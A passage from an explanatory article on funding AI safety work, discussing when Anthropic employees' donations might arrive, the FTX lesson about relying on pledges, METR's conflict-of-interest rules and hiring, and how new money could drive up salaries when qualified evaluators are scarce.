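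A delay of a few years could make a large difference. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. If a donor then takes a year to choose a project and find someone to lead it, and the organisation needs two years to start, its useful work begins in 2030. At 2.5 units a year, it would take until 2034 to match 10 units of direct work. Someone who thinks the decisions will come before then has a reason to give now, or to borrow against future wealth if that is possible. Jeff Kaufman of SecureBio argued similarly in December 2025 that if a large increase in donations was coming, an ordinary donor's money was worth more before it arrived.

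Organisations that spend expected donations too early take a different risk. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed after fraud by its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and charities that had counted on grants from its foundation lost them. Some also faced demands to return money. Gifts of Anthropic shares are much safer in that respect, because the company sells a real product and a fall in its value wouldn't oblige charities to repay past gifts. But an organisation that hired 40 people because of a pledge would still have to dismiss them if the gift never came.

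Rules against conflicts of interest will also keep some of the money away from the evaluators that need to grow. METR can't accept donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction, which protects its independence but closes off one of the largest new sources of money. Donors without such ties could therefore do the most good by funding METR, leaving AI company employees to support work that doesn't involve judging their employers. Anthropic says outside evaluation should eventually have pooled or government funding, although for now it pays Faculty directly.

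### Whether the field can use it

METR has raised a lot of money even with these restrictions. In August it announced about $71 million in commitments secured over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Donors may pay the commitments over several years, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, lack of money no longer seems to be METR's main difficulty. Barnes told Business Insider that it was struggling to hire enough researchers.

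METR's own report for March to June is more positive. METR had hired researchers from leading doctoral programmes, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of another non-profit. Both accounts could be accurate, because a progress report for supporters naturally emphasises successes, and demand for evaluators jumped soon after the period it covers.

Pay is high but may still be too low to compete with AI companies. METR's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Research* offers a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, and possibly much more for exceptional candidates. At the middle of that range, $71 million would cover the base pay of 50 researchers for about four years, excluding computing and other costs. Coefficient, which planned to hire about 70 people across all its causes this year, has found that some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety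 at an AI company. It was considering raising pay and expected other organisations in the field to do the same.

If qualified people remain scarce, much of the new money could raise salaries without producing much more work. Suppose the field employs 500 experts at $200,000 each, for $100 million a year. Donors double the budget, but only 50 newcomers are ready to start. If employers spend everything on pay, the average salary rises to about $364,000 ($200 million ÷ 550), and donors pay twice as much for 10% more people. In practice, employers would save some of the money or spend it on computers, and higher pay would attract more newcomers after a year or two.

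Higher pay for evaluators could also draw people away from government. Even the bottom of METR's pay range is almost twice the $130,000 that Horizon pays its middle grade of fellows. A technical expert who leaves a Senate office for an evaluator may be more useful in the new job, but the office then has to find a replacement.

There seem to be no public figures on vacancies across AI governance, so funders can't easily tell whether a grant has enlarged the field or moved people within it. They could find out by asking grantees how long each post stayed open and where the new hire came from. If most of an organisation's new staff came from other AI safety groups, the next grant would probably do more good if it paid for training.
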